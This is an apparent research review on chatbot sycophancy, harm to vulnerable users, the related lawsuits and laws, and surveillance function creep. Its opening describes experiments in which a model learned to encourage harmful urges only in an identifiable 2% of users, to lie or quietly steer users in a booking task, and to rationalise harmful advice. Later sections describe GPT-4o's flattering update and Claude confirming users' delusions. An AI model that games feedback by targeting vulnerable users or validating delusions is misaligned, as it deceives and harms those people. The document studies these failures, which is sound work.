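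| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

At first, every simulated user gave ratings of this kind, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues thought such uniform ratings were unrealistic for therapy, because many people value hard truths, so they reran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users rewarding encouragement. The background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

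The model learned to encourage harmful urges in the 2% and to give everyone else sound advice, although nobody had told it to treat the groups differently. Encouragement earned good ratings from the first group and bad ratings from the second, so the model could get the most reward by identifying which group a user belonged to. The result held when the notes no longer described anyone as gullible, because the model could use other differences between the users.

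Two attempts to prevent this mostly failed. Mixing in standard safety data made little difference, even when it was three-quarters of the training material. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model then steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to notice. When the researchers had a model trained on therapy conversations write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though written reasoning may not show how a model reaches its answers.

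The experiment involved no real users, its conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the researchers call the set-up for advice about harmful activities unrealistic. The same harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, but even the largest of these, with 27 billion parameters, is small by current standards. The experiment defined the 2% by how they rated replies, so they are not quite the same group as vulnerable users, whose age, mental state or isolation makes encouragement more likely to hurt them. A vulnerable person who never rates replies has no direct effect on the model's training, although the model may treat that person like similar users who do rate them.

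Still, the argument requires only that a few real users reward bad advice and that those users can be identified from their messages. Paid raters pose less of a risk because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

### What an average hides

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored about the same as before training.

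An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, 200 of them vulnerable, and sends each one a single reply. An update makes the chatbot safer for most people but much more dangerous for the vulnerable group:

| Harmful replies | 9,800 other users | 200 vulnerable users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 294 (3%) | 6 (3%) | 300 (3.0%) |
| After the update | 98 (1%) | 160 (80%) | 258 (2.6%) |

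The average improves, but a vulnerable user is now almost 27 times as likely to receive a harmful reply. A public benchmark with no questions that sound like they came from such a user would show only the fall from 3% to 1%.

As in *Gender Shades*, the solution is to report a separate rate for each group. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with vulnerable users, so testers have to look for such conversations or write them. They also have to know which cues the model responds to. Only the developer can check that properly, because no one else has the conversations the model was trained on.

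### Warmth and sadness

Vulnerable users can also get more sycophancy even when models aren't trained on their ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote real chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same, and retrained five models on the results. They then asked the models factual and medical questions, sometimes adding a sentence about the user's feelings.

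The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 12.1 points when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief. Models retrained in the same way on cold, concise replies were about as accurate as the originals or better, so the warmth was probably responsible, not the retraining itself. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a company relying on those tests would have missed the loss of accuracy.

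The gap shrank to 5.2 points when users showed dependence by expressing admiration for the model or deferring to it. A quiz question with a sad sentence added is also very different from what a depressed person might ask about their own life.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed this behaviour to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

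OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, newer data, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse. It called this an early assessment and gave no experiment separating the causes. It had seen cases in which the memory feature made sycophancy worse, but it offered no evidence that GPT-4o had singled out vulnerable users, as Williams and colleagues' model did.

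The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. It did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, as one would expect with a flattering model. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who tested the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about its changed tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update.

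Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to complete. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over problems with the model's behaviour or personality even if the quantitative results were good.

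GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own measure. In a passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a LessWrong post, the company reported a score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early data from real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. Outside researchers found a similar improvement. According to Klem and Peters, Kirgis and colleagues scored overt praise in long conversations on a scale up to 3, and ChatGPT's average fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5.

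Some users then complained that GPT-5 was too formal, so OpenAI made it warmer. According to a notice quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, internal tests found no increase in sycophancy. In October 2025 the company updated the default model again, this time with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that replies to people in distress fell short of the company's standards 65–80% less often, and introduces new tests for emotional reliance.

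### What reduces flattery, and at what cost

One remedy is to train a model on examples in which it sticks to a correct answer under pressure, but it may also learn to ignore good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy on four small open models. On one set of fact-checking questions, a Llama model became 33 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user merely disagreed, but also about 50 points less likely to fix a wrong answer after reading a note that contained the right one. Training for both skills at once worked better, but failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

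Short answers may be partly responsible for this trade-off. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that how often a model gives in and how often it corrects itself rise and fall together when it can't finish its reasoning, but not when it has room to think. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, all eight current models always changed their position when the evidence called for it, even when told to put accuracy first.

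Developers could instead change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop RLHF from increasing agreement. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.405 would cancel the raters' bias and leave the model agreeing 20% of the time, as it did before. They proved that no smaller change to the training result would stop the increase, but they did not try the method on a model. They note that another team had already reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty. The method depends on software that can recognise agreement with a false belief, and a model may learn to exploit that software's mistakes, for instance by agreeing in ways it doesn't detect.

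The cheapest remedy is an instruction. Pulipaka and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with one that put accuracy first and another that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. They scored coldness separately, counting replies that ignored or distorted what the user had said about their feelings:

| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
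|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | Under 2% | 8.2% | Under 1% |

In their example, a user believes the Earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A good reply says that the Earth is round and acknowledges that the humiliation hurt. The accuracy prompt tended to produce only the correction, and about half of these cold replies were serious failures. People in distress may need the acknowledgement most, so a company that tested only for sycophancy could make its product worse for them while its test scores improved.

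The balanced prompt avoided most of this drawback, but Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also advise against training models on their test, because a model could learn to score well with the automated judge without becoming more honest. Ten messages is also short compared with months of daily use, which their test doesn't cover.

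### The half that safety research took

Safety researchers have mostly studied models' tendency to flatter, not the people being flattered. Language models played the users in Williams and colleagues' experiment and in *FIGS*, and language models judged most of the replies in ELEPHANT. Sharma and colleagues asked people to choose between flattering and truthful answers, but deliberately used people other than the user with the misconception. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field and concluded that it did not examine at all how people perceive sycophancy. Cheng and several co-authors have since studied sycophancy's effects on users.

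The choice makes sense given what safety researchers wanted to know. Most of Sharma's co-authors worked at Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy paid for some of their computing. Williams and colleagues wanted a small, controlled example of how a reasonable-looking goal can produce a manipulative system, and a simulated user was enough for that. But their simulation stopped after one or two exchanges, so it provides no evidence of how encouragement would affect a real person who acted on it.

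## What is known about harm to vulnerable users

Research on real people has grown quickly since 2025. Company data show that many people in crisis use chatbots, and randomised experiments show that flattering advice makes ordinary adults less willing to mend a quarrel. The evidence that chatbots harm vulnerable people is weaker, because it comes mainly from chat logs, case reports and lawsuits, and people who are already unwell may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Some users also benefit. Most of the pressure on companies has come from bereaved families and state governments, and much less from either research community.

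### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI (2025), in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, estimated what share of ChatGPT's users show three kinds of warning sign in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users:

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
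| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows together would count some people twice, because one person can show more than one sign.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, asked outside clinicians to review the guides, and used a system that flags conversations. Such a system has to accept some false alarms to catch most real cases. When the signs are this rare, false alarms can make up much of the total.

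If 500 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, a system that catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else (about 300 people) reports 700 cases, or 0.07%. If only 125 people in a million show such signs, a system that catches 100 of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else (about 600 people) also reports 0.07%. The same reported figure can therefore come from true numbers that differ fourfold, even if the false-alarm rates differ by only 0.03 percentage points, and OpenAI didn't publish its false-alarm rate. It warned that the estimates might change materially, but it doesn't seem to have released new ones since.

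The figures also don't measure harm that ChatGPT has caused. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 300 people have schizophrenia, so any service with 800 million users would have many users with psychosis even if chatbots had no effect on them. The estimates do show that even a low rate of bad answers could affect many people. If ChatGPT gave bad answers to 1% of the 560,000 people in the first row, that would be 5,600 people a week.

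OpenAI published the estimates alongside its October 2025 update to GPT-5. It tested the update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind, and clinicians separately compared its replies with those of the older GPT-4o:

| Subject | Acceptable replies, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, updated GPT-5 | Clinicians' count of unwanted replies, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer |
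| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer |

The automated scores in the two middle columns probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI explains in its addendum to the GPT-5 system card that it built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly, so the earlier version was likely to score low. The clinicians saw smaller gains, but they compared the update with a different model. They also agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. A score of 97% therefore measures how well the model follows OpenAI's guides, which some experts would dispute in particular cases.

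OpenAI also estimated how much bad replies had decreased in real use, but it didn't say how common they had been, so nobody outside the company can work out how many people still receive them.

### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, go wrong. The study, led by Mrinank Sharma, who also led the 2023 sycophancy tests, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on several scales as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

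One scale measures "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation gives the user false beliefs. On this scale, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, and agreeing with a user about an imaginary government plot is severe. Another scale measures how vulnerable the user seems.

| What the model found | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| A severely vulnerable user, for example one in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
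| A severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

Claude most often put users at risk of distorted beliefs by sycophantically agreeing with them. It rarely invented facts. In one group of conversations, people described ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof that someone was stalking them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". The users built on each confirmation, and in most groups of this kind their beliefs became more distorted as the conversation went on. Some people then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of those who acted on a false belief showed no regret, so a company that relied on complaints would miss their cases.

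This evidence links a flattering reply to a real person who acted on it, which tests with simulated users can't do. The risk also rose with the user's apparent vulnerability. It was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% for software. But people in crisis also raise subjects on which any adviser could do more damage, so the pattern doesn't prove that Claude treats vulnerable people differently.

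Users gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to others. This is evidence that some people reward bad advice, which Williams and colleagues had to assume in their simulation. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because Claude had changed or because different people had started sending feedback.

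The study has weaknesses that affect its rates. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a severe case graded as moderate would count as agreement. The grading model also couldn't check facts outside the conversation. If a woman says her partner is abusive and Claude agrees, the model may grade this as a risky moral judgement even if she is right. But the rates in the last two rows of the table are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to go back and tell it.

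### Experiments with flattering advice

Only an experiment can show that flattery itself changes people. Cheng, who led the work on the ELEPHANT test, has run the best-known experiments. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 American adults were randomly assigned to flattering or more critical advice about a conflict with another person. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from Reddit, where most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

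| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, advice labelled as from AI or a person | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who received flattering advice with those who received critical advice. In the live chat, the differences were about 1 point and half a point on a seven-point scale. These effects are modest, but they came from a single conversation, and the flattering chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

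Neither the tone nor the label made a significant difference. People who believed a human had written the advice were swayed about as much as those who knew it came from AI, which is a reason to doubt that warning labels would help. The effect was stronger when participants thought the adviser was objective.

Participants also preferred the flattering advice, trusted it more and were more willing to use the chatbot again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the quality of the flattering advice 9% higher. They also found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. That person never spoke to the chatbot but may not get an apology because of it.

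These experiments are strong causal evidence, but for a narrower claim than harm to vulnerable users. The participants' average age was 38, and the researchers chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid upsetting anyone. "Dependence" in the title means trusting the chatbot and intending to use it again, not being unable to cope without it. The researchers asked people what they intended to do straight after they received the advice, so the results don't show whether anyone apologised later. Everyone received some kind of advice, so part of the gap may come from critical advice making people humbler rather than flattery making them more stubborn.

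### Cause or selection

Lonely and distressed people seek out chatbots for comfort, so heavy users could be lonelier than other people even if chatbots had no effect on them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a joint MIT and OpenAI study, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of chatbots from differences in who uses them. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

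People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. But participants chose how long to chat, so this is only a correlation. The study randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the kind of conversation, which supports causal conclusions about those, but their effects were small and mixed. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones left people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less dependent. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT was better or worse than none.

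Most of the clinical evidence on chatbots and delusions consists of individual cases. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no cases at the time, but reports from patients, relatives and journalists followed. He and his colleagues later searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found a few dozen whose use of chatbots seemed to have done harm, often by reinforcing delusions. The search can't show how common such harm is, because doctors don't routinely ask about chatbot use or record it. It also can't show whether these patients would have fared better without chatbots, because someone developing psychosis may find confirmation of a delusion in television broadcasts or number plates instead.

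A chatbot may reinforce a delusion more than a television does, because it responds to the person's particular belief, is available all night, and can supply new details each time the person returns. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, beliefs grew during the exchange and not only before it, which is consistent with this explanation. It is therefore plausible that chatbots worsen some delusions, but much less certain that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

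A randomised trial that gave some patients a less agreeable chatbot could answer part of this question. Researchers could also compare the same users before and after a sudden change to a commercial model, but only the company has the records needed to do this.

### People whom chatbots have helped

The best trial of a therapeutic chatbot found large benefits. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, which their team at Dartmouth College had trained on conversations written with the help of clinicians, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, gave about half of them the chatbot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Among Therabot's users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% and anxiety symptoms by 31%, and both improved more than in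 the waiting-list group.

People on a waiting list get neither attention nor the hope that treatment brings, so doing better than a waiting list doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. Staff in the trial also monitored the conversations and could step in, which nobody does for most users of ordinary chatbots. The result shows that a chatbot designed for treatment can help people under supervision, but it gives little evidence about what happens when the same people talk to a general assistant alone.

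Most evidence about ordinary companion apps comes from users' own reports. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend. Thirty of them said that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These answers deserve attention, but the survey reached only people who had kept using the app, so it missed anyone the app had harmed badly enough to make them quit, or worse.

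The benefits make the problem harder to solve, because the same features can help one person and hurt another. A chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide would protect its maker from some lawsuits, but it might cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to. Nobody can use the existing figures to work out whether more people are helped than harmed, because Therabot's trial measured symptoms, the Replika survey collected users' memories, and OpenAI counted warning signs.

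### What ethics researchers contributed

People formed attachments to chatbots long before modern language models. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that machines should never do some jobs that require human care. Many later ethics researchers developed this concern, studying when people trust a system too much and what they lose when an automated service replaces a professional.

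In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues analysed 582 Reddit posts about Replika from 2017 to 2021. They found that some users depended on the app emotionally and felt obliged to look after it because it seemed to have needs of its own. The posts predate ChatGPT, so evidence of unhealthy attachment was available before AI companies released their most popular products.

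Such studies seldom changed a model, partly because they relied on interviews and forum posts. These can show what dependence is like, but engineers need a score that rises or falls when training changes. Ethics researchers mostly couldn't retrain the commercial systems they criticised, and the makers of companion apps disclosed little about how their systems worked. Some researchers also thought that a machine shouldn't act as a therapist at all, and that improving it would only encourage companies to replace people.

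By 2025 some researchers had begun to connect the two communities' work. Moore, Grabb and colleagues turned guidelines for good therapy into tests for language models in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), which they presented at FAccT, a main AI ethics conference. They found that models encouraged delusional thinking, and they suggested that the likely reason was sycophancy, a subject safety researchers had studied. The study tested finished models, so it couldn't show which change in training would fix them.

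### Families in court

The first lawsuits to attract wide attention were against Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented or celebrity characters. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement. They settled before any trial, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

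Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had advised their 16-year-old son on how to end his life, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the case with 11 others that February. OpenAI supported joining the cases, and Raine's father opposed it. The order paused all 12 until the court system assigned them a judge. By December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

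The families' lawyers borrowed the idea of sycophancy from safety research. Their petition lists "heightened sycophancy," memory and a humanlike manner among the design choices that they say made people dependent on ChatGPT. These are one side's claims, and a complaint naturally quotes the worst messages. But the lawyers expect to obtain terabytes of company data, and a trial could reveal what OpenAI knew about vulnerable users, which researchers have had no way to find out.

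The families' cases depend heavily on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, they wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If so, this rule wouldn't apply, and the families would have to rely on other claims such as negligence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause the claim in a separate federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide who was at fault.

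One of the newest suits, which Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October, concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT kept talking to him after he said he was thinking of suicide, and that it romanticized death. If that is true, the improvements OpenAI announced six months earlier did not prevent this kind of failure.

### States and legislators

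California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was an early law written for companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell people that they are talking to AI if they might otherwise think it was human. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A New York law from November 2025 has similar rules on suicide and disclosure.

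These laws deal with suicide much more directly than with delusions or flattery. A chatbot could follow SB 243's rules on suicide and disclosure while assuring an adult user that his neighbours are spying on him. The experiments with labelled advice suggest that telling people they are talking to AI won't make them more sceptical of its praise. The extra protection for minors also doesn't cover many of the people in the lawsuits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths in the original petition, three of them of adults aged 23, 26 and 48.

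State attorneys general have used existing consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots as part of an inquiry that does not accuse them of wrongdoing.

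Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a company's voluntary protections can be unreliable. The company had restricted what minors could do on its service, but the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that the restrictions were incomplete and that a buyer could remove them. The company also planned to sell its users' private chats, many of them about mental health. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

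Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that a proposed $10 million deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer. By the eve of the auction on 1 December, 42 attorneys general were trying to stop it. A court-appointed independent monitor, whose appointment Oregon's attorney general announced in November in *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), was already reviewing the sale. A user who confided in a chatbot during a crisis can therefore face a second risk years later, from whoever owns the record.

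### Whether the problem is still neglected

Until 2025, harm to vulnerable users was neglected by every measure. Researchers had published few papers on it, OpenAI released a model without testing it for sycophancy, no funder had a regular programme on the subject, and no law dealt with it specifically. Some researchers had seen the danger and written about dependence, delusions and sycophancy by 2023, but their work stayed in separate fields, and no company had to act on it.

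By late 2026, harm to vulnerable users as a whole no longer falls between the AI ethics and AI safety communities. Two large AI companies have published estimates based on real conversations, *Science* has published experiments on the effects of flattery, and OpenAI has made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests. Companies also face lawsuits and new legal duties. Much of this followed deaths and news coverage, so it is weak evidence that the two communities would have solved the problem on their own.

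Some specific gaps remain. Delusions among adults now get far less legal attention than suicide among minors. Companies run their own tests, and outsiders have no agreed test of how a model treats a vulnerable person over months of use. Grants for independent research are still small. Most importantly, no published trial seems to have changed how a chatbot is trained and then followed vulnerable people to see whether they do better, so even a company that wanted to protect them would have to guess how much agreement from a chatbot is too much.

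## How surveillance widens without a decision

To protect users in crisis, a chatbot company has to check everyone's conversations for signs of one. It can then use the same checks for other purposes. Surveillance often grows like this, through small and mostly lawful steps, and language models speed it up by making it less work to read what people have written. AI ethics researchers have examined particular technologies such as face recognition, and AI safety researchers have worried about authoritarian governments using AI. Neither community has a standard test for monitoring that spreads gradually.

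### What function creep means

Surveillance drift is the widening of monitoring to new people, data or purposes in small steps, without anyone deciding on the overall expansion. Lawyers and sociologists call much of it function creep. Hundreds of publications use that term every year, but none had analysed the concept until *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defined it as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity" that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute.

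The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do. The change is transformative because the system ends up doing something different in kind, and imperceptible because each step looks like a little more of the same. People who accepted the original purpose might reject the new one, but they can object only if someone points out that it is new. Koops thinks people use the phrase "function creep" in an argument to draw attention to a change in quality that had looked like a change in quantity, and to call for a debate about it.

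Some new uses of surveillance are acceptable. Few people would mind if a city used its traffic cameras to find a kidnapped child. Koops notes that the literature is unclear about what is wrong with function creep. The most defensible complaint is that an organisation skipped a decision it should have made openly, which can be true even when the result is useful.

An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that definitions like Koops's treat function creep as an exception. It argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems, because the ability to take on new functions is one of their main features. This fits language models well. A number-plate reader can only read number plates, but a language model that sorts customer complaints needs only a new instruction to look for union organisers in staff emails. Since such a model never had an original purpose, questions about whether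 its use has strayed have to be about the data and the organisation using them.

### Five common steps

Many cases go through the same five steps, though not always in this order. Suppose a company archives its employees' messages:

1. **Collection for one purpose.** The company keeps the messages in case it needs them for a lawsuit.
2. **Cheap analysis.** Nobody ever had time to read the archive, but now a language model can.
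3. **A new use.** After a leak, the security team searches the messages of three suspects.
4. **A lower threshold.** The next search covers everyone, and it looks for people who seem likely to leak something.
5. **Routine.** Managers receive a weekly report on staff loyalty, and new employees have never known the office without it.

Nobody at this company proposed reading every message to rate people's loyalty. If someone had, the staff would probably have fought it.

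In 2020, for example, Microsoft's Productivity Score let managers see how often each named employee used email, chat and other software. Microsoft already held the data because it ran the software. After critics called the feature workplace surveillance, Microsoft removed the names within weeks, so this kind of widening can be reversed when people notice it early.

Denmark has lowered the threshold for registering people in its police DNA database, and each extension of the database had a legal basis. The police began it in 2000 to help solve serious crimes. They can now register anyone they have charged with an offence that carries 18 months or more in prison, and they use the database in all types of investigation. It grew to hold the profiles of more than 110,000 people, and under a European treaty other countries' police forces can request searches of it.

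### What it costs to read a million messages

The second step is the one that language models have changed. Suppose an organisation holds a million messages of 50 words each and wants to know which ones express a certain opinion. A person who reads 240 words a minute would need 3,472 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to read them all.

A recent experiment gives a price for the alternative. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had language models judge who or what had written thousands of documents, which averaged about 750 words. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, or 2.7 cents each, and also explained its judgements. If reading for opinions costs about the same, the comparison looks like this:

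| Reader | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People paid $25 an hour | 3,472 hours × $25 | $86,800 |
| Model, one message at a time | 1,000,000 × $0.027 | $27,000 |
| Model, 15 messages at a time | 66,667 × $0.027 | $1,800 |

The estimate in the middle row is too high because it uses the price of a 750-word document for every 50-word message. The last row is more realistic, and a smaller model might cost even less. The model will make mistakes, so someone should check the messages it flags. If it flags 1% of them, checking takes about 35 hours and adds roughly $870.

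The saving matters mainly because it changes who has to agree. A manager who wants to spend $87,000 on hiring readers has to ask for a budget and explain what the reading is for, and someone can refuse. The same manager could probably charge $1,800 to an existing software account. High costs used to force organisations to decide whether to carry out surveillance, even if nobody thought of the budget meeting as a protection for privacy.

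### From neighbourhood cameras to a national search

American number-plate cameras have gone through most of these steps in under ten years. Flock Safety started in Atlanta in 2017, selling cameras to homeowners' associations that wanted to catch burglars and car thieves. The cameras photograph every car that passes, and software records its plate, make and colour. Police forces soon became customers too, and Flock let them search one another's records, so a local camera could become part of a national network.

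In May 2025, 404 Media obtained logs showing that local and state police had run more than 4,000 searches of Flock's cameras that were either favours to federal agencies or possibly about immigration. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency responsible for deportations, had no contract with Flock. That month, 404 Media also reported that an officer in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety.

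Illinois had banned sharing licence plate records for immigration or abortion cases, but in August 2025 state officials found that federal border agents had been able to search cameras there. Flock, the camera company, then acknowledged that it had run trial programmes with federal agencies, and paused them. That November the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests.

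Town councils that approved cameras to catch car thieves never voted on using them in deportation, abortion or protest cases, and nobody else voted on all of these uses together. An officer could run a search with almost no effort by typing a reason and pressing a button. Many of the searches were surely for stolen cars and missing people, as the councils intended.

The public knows about the others only because Flock's software logged a reason for each search. The Illinois law didn't stop the drift by itself, because nobody could enforce it until someone had read the logs. An organisation that analyses messages with a language model may not keep a comparable record.

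### Research that feeds surveillance patents

Researchers can contribute to surveillance without deciding to. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues looked at more than 19,000 papers on computer vision, which develops software to interpret images, and more than 23,000 patents that followed from such research. They examined a random subset of 100 papers and patents in detail. According to Nature Asia, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents in that subset extracted data about people.

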